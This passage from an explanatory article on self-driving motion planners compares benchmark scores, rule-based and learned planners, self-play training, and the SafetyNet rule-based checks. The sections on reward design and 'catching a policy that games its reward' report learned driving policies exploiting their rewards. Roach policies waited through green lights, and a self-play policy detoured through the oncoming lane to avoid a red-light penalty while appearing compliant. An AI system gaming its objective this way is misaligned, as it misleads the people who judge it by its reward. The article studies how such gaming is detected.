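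Asking the expert what to do during training doesn't always help. Rajaraman and colleagues constructed problems in which the learner's shortfall relative to the expert grows with T², where T is the number of steps, for any method, including DAgger. This happens because the learner eventually reaches situations that never came up in training and has no information about how to act in them.

### The nuPlan benchmark

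Closed-loop tests can measure how much these errors matter on ordinary streets. Many researchers use nuPlan, a dataset and simulator from the driverless-car company Motional. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset, which contains 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, with no night driving or heavy rain. The planner receives a detailed map and the positions of other road users. Motional computed these positions afterwards from the recordings, and they are much more accurate than a moving car's own estimates. The benchmark therefore tests planning almost separately from perception.

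Each scenario starts from a recorded moment and lasts 15 seconds. A planner gets three scores, which most researchers report on a scale from 0 to 100:

- The open-loop score measures how close the planned path is to the one the human driver took over the next eight seconds.
- For the non-reactive closed-loop score, the planner drives the car while everyone else repeats their recorded movements, even if that means driving into it.
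- For the reactive closed-loop score, the other vehicles follow their lanes and adjust their speed to whatever is ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements.

Both closed-loop scores combine a weighted average with four multipliers. The average gives a weight of 5 to keeping enough time before a possible collision, 5 to progress along the route, 4 to the speed limit and 2 to comfort. The multipliers reduce the result, often to zero, if the car causes a collision, leaves the road, drives against the traffic or hardly moves.

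For example, suppose a car stays behind the cyclist and covers only 60% of the distance that the human driver did, but is otherwise perfect. It scores (5 + 3 + 4 + 2) ÷ 16 = 0.875, or 87.5 out of 100. If it overtakes and hits the oncoming car, it scores 0. A high overall score is still weak evidence of safety, because the benchmark averages over scenarios. A planner that crashes in one of twenty scenarios and is perfect in the rest scores 95, while one that never crashes but always covers only 60% of the human's distance scores 87.5.

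### Good forecasts and bad driving

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tested several planners on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, a selection now known as Val14.

| Planner | Type | Open loop | Closed loop, non-reactive | Closed loop, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
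| PlanCNN | learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Open | learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM | rule-based | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | rule-based | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human path | replay | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) was more than twenty years old at the time. It is a single formula for how hard to accelerate:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the safety margin, while a and δ are constants that an engineer sets by hand. On an empty road, the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. If the gap shrinks to s\*, the last term equals 1 and the car stops accelerating or slows down. A search through the map finds the lane to follow. IDM can't steer around anything, but it drove better than every learned planner in the comparison.

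PDM-Open had the best open-loop forecasting score but was among the worst planners at driving in closed loop. Dauner and colleagues deliberately built it as a simple network that receives only the centreline of the route and the car's own recent motion. It has no information about other road users, so its top score reflects badly on the open-loop test. In closed loop, it extrapolates its own errors. In one scenario they illustrate, its planned path is already going wrong after half a second, and the car eventually leaves the road.

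Some changes to these planners raised one score but lowered the other. A version of PDM-Open without the centreline scored 69 in open loop and 51 in reactive traffic. When Dauner and colleagues added the last two seconds of the car's motion as an input, its open-loop score rose to 72 and its reactive score fell to 38. Making IDM accelerate more gently brought its forecasts closer to the human path, raising its open-loop score from 38 to 48, but cut its reactive score from 77 to 54. Among the learned planners, PlanCNN drove best but had the lowest open-loop score. It doesn't receive the car's own state as an input, and Dauner and colleagues suspect that this helped its driving.

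Karnchanachari and colleagues found a similar split. Their version of Urban Driver scored 90 to IDM's 30 in open loop, but 67 to IDM's 76 in reactive traffic. When they trained Urban Driver only on Las Vegas, its reactive score was 57 there and 18 in Singapore, where people drive on the left. Some later papers, including *LAP* (2025), which presents a learned planner, use only the closed-loop scores.

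### How PDM-Closed chooses a path

PDM-Closed, the other rule-based planner in the table, improves on IDM by trying out several versions of it before every decision:

1. It searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route and extracts their centreline.
2. It forecasts the movements of other road users for eight seconds by assuming that they keep their current speed and direction.
3. It proposes 15 paths by running IDM with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, along the centreline and along lines one metre to either side.
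4. It simulates four seconds of each proposal, including how the car's controller would follow it, since a car never follows a planned path exactly.
5. It scores the simulated paths for progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules, with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's own.
6. It chooses the path with the best score, but brakes hard if even that path would lead to a collision within two seconds.

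Dauner and colleagues removed parts of the planner to see what each contributed. Its reactive score fell from 92 to 89 without the sideways options, to 88 without the choice of speeds and to 86 without the forecast. No single part accounts for the 15-point lead over plain IDM.

On the street with the cyclist and the parked van, PDM-Closed would forecast the cyclist riding straight into the back of the van, because it assumes that nobody turns. It can't change lanes, and a one-metre offset is too little for a proper overtake, so it would probably stay behind the cyclist and then get stuck behind the van. According to *AGENTS-LLM* (2025), which describes a method for generating difficult traffic scenarios, PDM-Closed brakes and stays stopped when every proposal breaks a rule. PDM-Closed also benefits from matching the benchmark's scoring formula, and that benefit might not carry over to a real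 street.

Dauner and colleagues also built PDM-Hybrid, in which a network corrects the part of PDM-Closed's path that lies more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the car drives exactly as it does with PDM-Closed, while the open-loop score doubles from 42 to 84. When they let the network correct the whole path, the reactive score dropped from 92 to 58. An early version of PDM-Hybrid beat 24 other teams to win the 2023 nuPlan competition, which averaged the three scores.

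### Scores since 2023

Many newer learned planners use diffusion, in which a network starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a path. Different noise can lead to different paths, so the planner can propose both waiting and overtaking rather than a compromise between them. In *ExecDiffuser*, Pei, Liang and colleagues (2026) report that Diffusion Planner, a well-known planner of this kind, scores 82.4 on Val14 in reactive traffic, and that their own planner scores 87.1. The hand-written PDM-Closed scores 92.1. In non-reactive traffic, the newer planner nearly matches PDM-Closed, scoring 92.4 to its 92.8.

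Planners that combine learning with rules do better still. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) lists a version of Diffusion Planner with rule-based refinement at 92.9 in reactive traffic, and *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) reached 94.2 by choosing between PDM-Closed and a partly learned planner. Policies trained by reinforcement learning also do well without copying human drivers, with 90.6 for CaRL and 93.8 for GIGAFLOW. The remaining gap on this benchmark therefore applies to planners trained by imitation, as the theory would suggest, and not to learned planners in general.

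A second set of scenarios, Test14-hard, seems to favour learning more, but the researchers who assembled it picked scenarios that PDM-Closed handles badly. PDM-Closed scores only 75.2 there in reactive traffic, about the same as the 74.6 that Pei and colleagues report for their planner. *RAD-LAD* (2026) presents a newer rule-based planner that can change lanes and replan its route, and that planner scores 80.5. Many of the scenarios were evidently hard for PDM-Closed because it couldn't change lanes. The best hybrids, such as *MISTY* (2026) with 82.2, score slightly higher than the newer rule-based planner.

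Pei and colleagues also found that a planner can get better at proposing paths without getting better at choosing among them. When they trained a planner to propose better candidates but left its method of choosing unchanged, the average score of the best available candidate rose from 90.33 to 91.36, while that of the candidate it chose fell from 89.82 to 89.64. They therefore trained a second network to choose. Before it does, hand-written rules still discard any path that leaves the road or leads to an immediate collision, and the car makes an emergency manoeuvre if no path passes.

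A safer planner can also get a lower overall score. On Val14, the planner in *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) scored better on collisions than Diffusion Planner, with 94.0 against 93.0, and left more time before possible collisions. But it made less progress, so its overall score was 81.4 against 82.7.

### Why replayed human driving scores only 80

In reactive traffic, the recorded human path scores 80, twelve points below PDM-Closed. This doesn't show that PDM-Closed drives better than a person, because the replay follows the recorded path whatever happens, while the simulated vehicles around it no longer do what the recorded ones did. For example, if the human driver pulled out because another car slowed down to make room, the replay pulls out even if the simulated car doesn't slow down, whereas a real driver would have waited. In non-reactive traffic, where the other cars behave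 as they did on the day, the same path scores 94. Dauner and colleagues attribute part of the remaining loss to the simulated controller, which sometimes drifts off the path.

The reactive score therefore depends on how the other vehicles drive, and in the standard version they all use IDM. They stick to the centre of their lanes, and Dauner and colleagues considered them unrealistically passive. They also move much as PDM-Closed assumes traffic will move. Karnchanachari and colleagues warned that this might give the IDM planner an unfair advantage.

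Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, tested this by replacing the IDM vehicles with a diffusion model trained on recorded traffic. It controls the vehicles most likely to interact with the car, while the rest repeat their recorded movements. The simulated drivers can change lanes, cut in and edge around obstacles. Peng and colleagues ran the same planners in both kinds of traffic, on an ordinary set of scenarios and on Test14-hard:

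| Planner | Ordinary, IDM traffic | Ordinary, learned traffic | Hard, IDM traffic | Hard, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| IDM (rule-based) | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |

Scores fell for the rule-based planners and rose for most of the learned ones, though an older network that plans from an overhead image of the scene lost a point or two. PDM-Closed kept a small lead in the ordinary scenarios. In the hard ones, it went from six points ahead of Diffusion Planner to eight points behind, although neither planner had changed.

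The new traffic may favor planners that learned from similar recordings, because the model that generates it learned to move like the recorded drivers. IDM traffic may likewise favor planners based on IDM. The rise of the replayed human path to 94.3 could reflect either more realistic traffic or this bias, because the simulated cars may be doing roughly what the original ones did. But by Peng and colleagues' measures, the time gaps and variety of movements were much closer to the recordings than under IDM, so the old reactive score probably overstated the lead of rule-based planners.

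### Sixteen textbook planners on one perception system

In all of these tests, the planner receives nearly perfect information about its surroundings. A hand-written planner might do worse than a learned one with a real car's perception, which misses objects and misjudges distances. Look tested this by replacing only the planner in UniAD, an end-to-end system from 2023. UniAD turns camera images into a list of road users, forecasts of their movements and a map of the drivable area, and its learned planner uses these to choose a path.

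The sixteen replacements combine four ways of finding a path with four ways of deciding how to drive along it. The path can follow the road or come from A\*, a grid search; hybrid A\*, which searches only curves that a car can drive; or RRT\*, which grows a tree of random samples. One driving method picks the best of many sampled curves. Another uses numerical optimisation to adjust steering and speed, a third searches for a safe speed at each point of a fixed path, and the fourth chooses from speeds and turning rates that the car can reach within half a second. All sixteen planners receive UniAD's output with no extra map, and each sends the same controller a plan of six points spaced half a second apart.

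Look ran the planners in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from recordings, renders photorealistic camera images as the car moves, and adds cars that may stand still, approach, cross or steer straight at the vehicle. The score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a rating for safety and comfort. Across 436 scenarios, UniAD's own planner scored 32.0. Nine of the textbook planners scored higher and seven lower, though only six of the higher scores and two of the lower ones differed from UniAD's by more than two standard errors. The best planner, hybrid A\* with numerical optimisation, scored 41.8. RRT\* with the same optimisation scored 41.0, so the result doesn't depend on a single combination of methods. Look had tuned the planners on other data and did not adjust them for HUGSIM.

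The improvement was largest with stationary cars, at 18.8 points, and oncoming cars, at 17.8 points. UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the best textbook planner hit it in 13. In one of these scenarios, a car is stopped twenty metres ahead. The perception system has detected the car, but UniAD's planner keeps going and hits it after four seconds. The textbook planner passes it on the left.

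Caution can't explain most of the textbook planner's gain over UniAD's planner. The textbook planner does start more slowly, reaching 2.2 metres per second after one second, compared with 3.5 for UniAD's. But the gain was only 4.0 points in the scenarios where it was much slower, and 14.6 where the two drove at nearly the same speed.

The swap also helps separate planning faults from perception faults. When an end-to-end system crashes, engineers often can't tell whether it failed to detect the danger or detected it and chose the wrong action. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to the planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, so either planning or perception could be at fault. In the remaining 20, the textbook planner didn't hit a car but also didn't finish the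 route.

The 31 cases are good but not quite conclusive evidence of planning faults. The two planners use the same perception software, but once they steer differently, the cameras record different images. A finished route proves that perception was good enough for one way of driving through the scenario, but UniAD's planner may still have had inaccurate information when it went wrong. Look suggests running the planners on the simulator's true object positions, which would help to settle both these cases and the 131 unclear ones.

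Look's open-loop results also show that such tests reveal little about driving. On nuScenes, another collection of recorded drives, the planner closest to the human path had an average error of 0.735 metres, compared with 0.947 for UniAD. That planner scored 34.9 in HUGSIM, while the HUGSIM winner had a larger nuScenes error of 0.871 metres. The collision rates also depended on how collisions were checked. The planner with the smallest error collided more often than UniAD under UniAD's own rough check (0.75% against 0.28%) but less often under a stricter check that used the car's true outline (0.14% against 0.53%).

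### Where the textbook planners fall short

The best textbook planner had no advantage against cars that steer at the vehicle, scoring 12.9 to the 13.9 of UniAD's planner. UniAD's forecasts don't anticipate that such a car will turn, so a planner that relies on them can choose the wrong action however carefully it plans. In the textbook planner's worst cases, its vehicle was hit, while the vehicle driven by UniAD's planner was moving faster and had already gone past when the other car arrived. The textbook planner also left its route more often at turns, because UniAD's map of the drivable area often missed the road the planner needed to take.

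Look points out that HUGSIM adds only cars, not cyclists or pedestrians, and does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane. The missing penalty could inflate the score of a planner that tends to swing around stationary cars, since on nuPlan, which does penalise it, the searched paths lost points for cutting through the oncoming lane. No hand-written planner was best in every test. The winner in HUGSIM scored 81.6 on Val14 in non-reactive traffic, compared with 90.0 for the textbook planner that did best there.

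The experiment also involves only one learned system, and a fairly old one. On the same 436 scenarios, a newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9, about three points above the best textbook planner. It did better in the easy and medium scenarios, slightly better in the extreme ones, and worse in the hard ones, at 30.6 against 34.8. Since WA-JEPA doesn't use UniAD's perception, its lead could come from recognising the scene better, planning better, or both. Look's method could separate the two only in a system that outputs the objects it detects and its forecasts in a form another planner can use.

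## Driving policies trained by self-play

CaRL and GIGAFLOW, two of the planners with high nuPlan scores, learned by reinforcement learning in simulation, without copying human driving. If such a policy drifts towards a cyclist during training, it carries on from there and practises recovering. GIGAFLOW learned by *self-play*, in which a policy practises against copies of itself, as the best-known Go programs did. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Apple applied the method to traffic. GIGAFLOW is the name of the team's simulator, but other researchers also use it for the policy.

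### How copies of one driver learn from each other

The simulator runs 38,400 worlds at once. Each is a version of one of eight synthetic towns, which the software stretches, shears and mirrors into 128 variants, and each holds up to 150 road users. A single neural network controls all of them, from road users the size of a pedestrian to vehicles seven metres long. Training repeats a cycle:

1. The simulator places the road users at random and gives each a destination, often with a few waypoints on the way.
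2. Every 0.3 seconds, the network receives each road user's view of the scene and picks an action for it.
3. The simulator moves everyone and calculates a separate reward for each.
4. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward each driver could expect from its situation. Comparing the estimate with what followed shows which actions turned out better or worse than expected.
5. The training algorithm makes the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely, in small steps. It skips the roughly 80% of moments that went much as expected, such as driving along a clear road.
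6. The updated network takes over all the road users, and the cycle starts again.

The other drivers therefore improve along with the learner. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested successive versions of the policy on a road where an obstruction forces several lanes into one. After 100 million steps of experience, the drivers left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided each other but couldn't merge across several lanes. After 100 billion, they all got through reliably.

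Each driver receives its own speed, steering angle and position in the lane, along with the speed limit, nearby traffic lights, and points that mark the lanes and road edges. It also receives the position, heading, speed and size of the 20 nearest road users within 200 metres, but not their destinations. It chooses from 12 actions, which combine four changes in forward acceleration with three in sideways acceleration. On the street with the parked van, the policy would have to work out from these inputs alone that the cyclist is about to swing out. In training, another copy of the same network would have controlled the cyclist, which would have had a smaller body than a car.

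A driver earns 1 point for each waypoint or destination it reaches. It loses between 0 and 3 points for a collision, plus 0.1 for every metre per second of speed. It also loses up to 3 points for leaving the road and up to 1 for running a red light. Smaller terms cover harsh acceleration, lane position, driving against the traffic and reversing. The simulator draws most of these reward weights at random for each driver and gives them to that driver as input. For hitting something at 10 metres per second, the most reckless driver loses 1 point and the most careful loses 4. Drivers can't see each other's weights, so every driver has to cope with some neighbours that run red lights and a few that drive the wrong way. The researchers also had up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. After training, engineers can make the same network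 drive carefully by setting the reward weights to careful values.

The full run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The researchers put the cost at under $5 per million kilometres, which makes the total less than $8,000.

### Outside benchmarks and the 3 million kilometres

The researchers then tested the policy in three simulators it had never trained in. On nuPlan it scored 93.8, against 92.2 for the best earlier planner that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues list. On three sets of routes in CARLA, a widely used simulator with staged hazards, it scored 93, 99 and 92 out of 100, while the best hand-written planner scored 90, 92 and 83 in the same set-up. In Waymax, which is based on Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers reviewed all 187 and judged that the policy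 could have avoided only five. They attributed the rest to the simulated traffic or to scenarios that began with vehicles already overlapping. That explanation is plausible, but the researchers were assessing their own policy.

They also report that the trained drivers cover more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents, which include any collision or departure from the road. For comparison, they cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers, and as many as one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. These human figures differ more than thirtyfold, so the comparison depends heavily on the roads and on what counts as a crash.

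The test was also easier than the training. Only 50 vehicles shared each world, all driven by the same policy with weights that put safety first, and none was as small as a pedestrian. The researchers removed the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion, used ordinary traffic-light timing, padded the vehicle size given to the policy by 10 centimetres on each side, and let the policy act 15 times a second instead of about three. The distances and times imply an average speed of only about 20 km/h. The figure measures how rarely careful drivers collide when they share one policy and have accurate information about each other, not how the policy would do among people, who follow other habits, or with a real car's sensors.

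### When waiting or crashing pays

GIGAFLOW adds up nine kinds of reward, and a sum like this can give the highest total to unwanted behaviour. Suppose a designer gives the car behind the van 1 point for every second it is centred in its lane and clear of other road users, plus 100 points for reaching the end of the street. The exercise ends on arrival or after 300 seconds. Driving properly takes 60 seconds and earns 60 + 100 = 160 points, while stopping behind the van until time runs out earns 300.

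A second designer drops the points per second and instead deducts 1 point for each second of delay and 1,000 for a collision. Waiting behind the cyclist until both have cleared the van takes 20 seconds and so loses 20 points. Squeezing past causes no delay but hits the cyclist once in 100 attempts, for an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 points, so a policy that maximises reward will squeeze past. Any penalty above 2,000 would make waiting the better choice. But if squeezing past caused a collision only once in 10,000 attempts, the penalty would have to exceed 200,000. A penalty that large brings back the first problem, because a policy early in training crashes on most trips and soon learns not to set off.

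By my arithmetic on GIGAFLOW's published formulas, a driver that stays parked in its lane forever collects rewards worth at most about 0.2 points, far less than the reward for reaching a single destination. The incentive to run long red lights was harder to remove. Each 0.3-second step multiplies the value of later rewards by 0.999, so a ten-second wait lowers the value of a destination by about 3%, and a 100-second wait by about 28%. If running a red light loses 0.2 points, a driver would do best to wait at a ten-second light but run a 100-second one. The researchers therefore kept red lights to ten seconds or less in training, and found that the policy still waited at much longer ones in the benchmarks.

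In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied eight simple checks to reward functions from earlier research on learned driving and found flaws in nearly all of them.

### CaRL's simpler reward

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) shows how a reward that adds up several terms can trap a policy during training, even when better driving would earn more. The paper studies Roach, an earlier planner whose reward adds up terms for matching a desired speed, position and heading, all calculated by hand-written rules. A car waiting at a red light matches its desired speed of zero, so it earns points the whole time. Some policies learned to stay stopped through the short green phase and collect more points at the next red light.

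The researchers proposed a reward with one main source:

reward at each step = (percentage of the route just completed) × (soft penalties) − (terminal penalty)

A soft penalty multiplies points by a factor between 0 and 1, so speeding reduces the points for that stretch of road. A collision or a red-light violation ends the exercise and subtracts 1 point. Completing the whole route is worth 100 points, so a car that waits forever earns nothing more, and one that crashes halfway loses the other 50. The deterrent weakens towards the end of the route. With 2 points left to collect, a car that crashes loses only 3, including the 1-point penalty.

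Jaeger and colleagues trained policies with both rewards and varied the batch size, which is the number of simulated moments the algorithm averages over before each adjustment. Large batches matter because they let engineers spread the training over many machines. The scores are from CARLA, out of 100:

| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (sum of terms) | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL (route completion) | 21 | 38 |

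With the larger batch, the Roach policy got stuck standing still on many routes, which kept its position and heading rewards high and lost only the speed reward. To do better, it had to learn both to accelerate and to steer, but accelerating without steering takes a car out of its lane and loses the other rewards. By the end of training, it had begun to accelerate but still couldn't steer. The researchers suspect that small batches help because their random variation, which large batches average out, can move a policy out of a local optimum like this one.

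After 300 million steps of training, CaRL scored 64 in CARLA, 42 points above Roach. A hand-written planner scored 73, but it had advance information about which staged hazard was coming. On nuPlan, a scenario keeps running after the car finishes its route, so the researchers added a constant bonus to the simple reward for every moment without a major infraction.

A version of CaRL trained for a billion steps scored 93.1 on nuPlan, close to GIGAFLOW's score. It used a thousandth as many samples but a similar amount of computation, because GIGAFLOW's simulator is much faster. CaRL trains one car among the simulator's own traffic, so self-play isn't necessary for a score at this level. *DriveZero* (2026) compared the two approaches directly and found no consistent advantage for self-play. Self-play may help policies handle more varied traffic than these benchmarks contain, which is why Jaeger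 and colleagues consider it promising for real roads.

### Catching a policy that games its reward

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu in Estonia tried to reproduce GIGAFLOW's approach on a map of their own city. Their work provides a clear example of *reward gaming*, or earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Their networks were a tenth of the size of GIGAFLOW's and had far less practice. The one that was better at avoiding collisions scored 29 on the CARLA routes where GIGAFLOW scored 93.

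In the Tartu simulator, a red light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and the training reward penalises a car for crossing it. The policy sometimes steered the car into the oncoming lane, round the end of the line and through the junction. This incurred no penalty, so a tester who looked only at the reward would have concluded that the car had obeyed the light.

The researchers caught the detour by testing the policy in CARLA, which judges red lights differently, and then watching recordings of 110 violations. About 84% came from the difference between the two definitions, because the car had already crossed the line when the light changed but hadn't fully entered the junction. In the other 16%, the car took the detour. The independent measure was enough to reveal a possible problem, but somebody had to watch the recordings to tell gaming from a difference in definitions.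 A tester could confirm the diagnosis by blocking the oncoming lane and checking whether the car now stops. GIGAFLOW ran almost no red lights, although Sisask and colleagues believe its reward was very similar, and they don't explain the difference.

The researchers also tested whether the policy used give-way lines. They built 63 scenes in which two cars approach a junction, one on the main road and one on a side road with a give-way line, and would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. When the researchers hid the lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scene. Both cars ran the same policy, so it could learn a convention that works between copies of itself but contradicts the traffic code. A policy could therefore drive a long distance in self-play without incident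 and still have this fault.

Subtle gaming can remain after the obvious form has gone. Most of the Roach policies eventually stopped waiting at green lights, but Jaeger and colleagues noticed that the final policy still slowed down as it approached them, presumably to reach them on red. A tester could detect this by comparing approach speeds at green lights with speeds on similar roads without lights.

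### From simulation to the road

Self-play policies train with exact information about everything nearby. *Pictura* (2026) notes that hardly any on-board sensors can supply this. GIGAFLOW, however, coped with the milder perception errors in the nuPlan and Waymax data.

Real vehicles also respond differently to commands. The Tartu policies made no meaningful progress even in another simulator, CARLA, until the researchers randomly varied the strength of steering and acceleration by up to 10% during training, without including the variation in the policies' inputs. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises GIGAFLOW for using synthetic maps and uniform vehicle dynamics, although GIGAFLOW did vary the vehicles' size and responsiveness.

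The behaviour of other people may be the hardest difference to deal with. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads, because people can't coordinate with a car they can't predict. GIGAFLOW scored 0.62 on a Waymo test of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. The recordings themselves scored 0.72, and a policy that never moves scored 0.50. A small amount of human data may help a lot. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) added 30 minutes of human driving to self-play and produced policies that coordinate well with human drivers.

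In 2026 several teams began adapting self-play policies to real camera images. *TerraTransfer* (2026) uses a self-play policy as the teacher for an end-to-end system. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains the policy on simplified images instead of exact positions. *Argus* (2026) also trains the policy on simple drawn camera views at first, then teaches it to treat a photograph and a drawing of the same scene alike, so that it can drive from photographs alone.

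A policy that works with real images must still be transferred to a real car. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, and Jaeger and colleagues left that step for future work. Sisask and colleagues intend to drive in Tartu but consider their collision rates too high. Companies can test such policies without publishing how they trained them, so the research literature is an incomplete record of road tests.

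Related methods have come closer to real-world use. *Argus* cites an earlier policy trained in simulation on images with every pixel labelled by type, such as road or vehicle. It worked on a real vehicle once perception software produced the same labels from real images. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) adapts policies trained by reinforcement learning, without self-play, to a real vehicle in stages. The first stage replaces the simulator's exact overhead view with a rougher one. After this change, the collision rate in training for one of its three algorithms fell sharply, to between 31% and 48%, but largely because the car became much more cautious and covered much shorter distances.

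## A learned planner with a rule-based check on San Francisco streets

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner, trained by imitation, that drove a real car through downtown San Francisco. Its developers did not trust it to drive alone, so they put a layer of hand-written checks between the planner and the car's controls. If a planned path fails a check, the layer replaces it with one that passes.

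The team worked at Level 5, formerly the self-driving division of the ride-hailing company Lyft. Woven Planet, a Toyota subsidiary, announced in July 2021 that it had completed its purchase of the division (Woven Planet, 2021).

### The network and the checks

The network receives the recent positions, sizes and types of nearby road users from the car's perception software, along with a detailed map, the state of the traffic lights and the route. At each step, it chooses how sharply to steer and how quickly to change the acceleration. A simple model of the car's motion then turns these choices into a path, capping any value that exceeds the car's limits.

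The team trained the network on 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. To counter the drift that affects imitation learning, they artificially displaced the car in training examples so that the network would also learn to return to the human driver's path.

The hand-written layer then tests each path in three ways:

- **Physical limits.** Acceleration, steering and the abruptness of changes in either must stay within bounds that the team obtained from vehicle tests and usually tightened for comfort.
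- **Traffic law.** The path must not run a red light or a stop sign, violate another road user's right of way or leave the drivable surface.
- **Collisions.** A separate module forecasts where other road users will be. The path must not overlap with any of them at any step, and it must keep enough distance and time from the vehicle ahead.

The car follows a path that passes every test without changing it. If a path fails, the layer generates alternatives that follow the lane. Some hold a speed, some hold a distance to the vehicle ahead, and some make an emergency stop. It runs the same tests on these and picks the one closest to the network's path:

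τ = argmin ‖τ̄ − τᵢ‖₂

τ̄ is the path the network proposed, and the τᵢ are the alternatives that passed. If the proposed path squeezed past the cyclist, for example, the layer would probably select one that slows down slightly and stays behind, since stopping completely would be further from the original plan.

### Results in simulation and on the road

Vitelli and colleagues tested the system in closed loop on another 80 hours of recorded driving. The simulated road users kept to their recorded paths but could slow down to avoid a collision.

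| Events per 1,000 miles | Network alone | Network with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passiveness | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The checks cut collisions by 95% but increased passiveness by 29.5%. The car counted as passive when it fell behind the recorded human driver while travelling more than 5 metres per second slower. Vitelli and colleagues consider the increase a necessary trade-off for fewer collisions.

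The network alone had a collision every 11 miles, and with the checks it had one about every 217 miles. That is still far worse than human drivers, who go about 15,400 miles between crashes even at the highest crash rate GIGAFLOW's developers cite. The SafetyNet count includes any approach within 5 centimetres of an obstacle, another road user or the road's edge, so some of these collisions would not have been crashes, but that is unlikely to explain a seventyfold difference.

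Vitelli and colleagues examined the paths that the checks had rejected and found that the network often cut corners too closely. It also made errors around large vehicles, apparently because it treated all vehicles as about the same size, and one of its paths would have hit a bus. Near traffic lights, it sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic. The team attributes this last fault to the artificial displacements in the training data, which were meant to remedy drift.

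The checks did not prevent every failure. In one simulated case, the network brought the car close to the line separating it from oncoming traffic, which no check prohibited. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and the replacement path left too little room between the two vehicles.

The car drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with human safety drivers on board. It merged, yielded to pedestrians and steered around parked cars. The hand-written layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time, which measures only how often the checks found a fault. Vitelli and colleagues say this confirms that the network can drive safely more than 90% of the time, but the checks may have rejected some good paths and passed some bad ones.

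The trial was also far too short to measure a crash rate. At the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, a 150-mile trial would have 0.7 collisions on average, and about half of such trials would have none.

### Why Woven Planet made the learned planner its default

By November 2021 the learned planner was the default on the company's test cars in San Francisco and Palo Alto. In *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco*, Niendorf and Agon (2021) explain that writing rules for every conceivable event might be limiting how fast engineers could develop driverless cars and bring them to new places. Using a single network made the software much simpler and let engineers improve the planner by adding data. Early versions crossed the lane boundary and left the road on turns. The team suspected that the training data contained too few turns, and after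 they added more, the car stayed in the centre of its lane.

Niendorf and Agon also describe a routine use of the hand-written layer. If the network chose to stop too close to a red light, the layer made the car stop at a set minimum distance. The company could therefore guarantee that behaviour without waiting for a retrained network. Niendorf and Agon support the learned planner with examples, but do not compare its crash rate with that of the older rule-based planner.

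Toyota did not turn the programme into its own robotaxi service. Woven Planet changed its name to Woven by Toyota in April 2023. When Toyota (2023) announced a new chief executive for the subsidiary that September, his predecessor, James Kuffner, said the subsidiary was moving from early development to mass production. Woven by Toyota's *Driving the Future of Autonomous Mobility Forward* (2025) reported a preliminary agreement between Toyota and Waymo, in which the subsidiary expected to play a supporting role. In October 2026 Toyota (2026) announced that it would build electric cars for Waymo's robotaxi service and begin testing them in Japan in 2027. The cars will use Waymo's driving technology.

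Toyota plans to introduce a driver-assistance system for private cars from 2028. Loupia (2026), in *Toyota veut des voitures capables de presque conduire toutes seules dès 2028*, describes it as AI held within guardrails and far from fully end-to-end. The general idea behind SafetyNet has therefore outlasted the San Francisco programme at Toyota, although the new system may not use the same planner or checks.

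### A minimum distance with a proof

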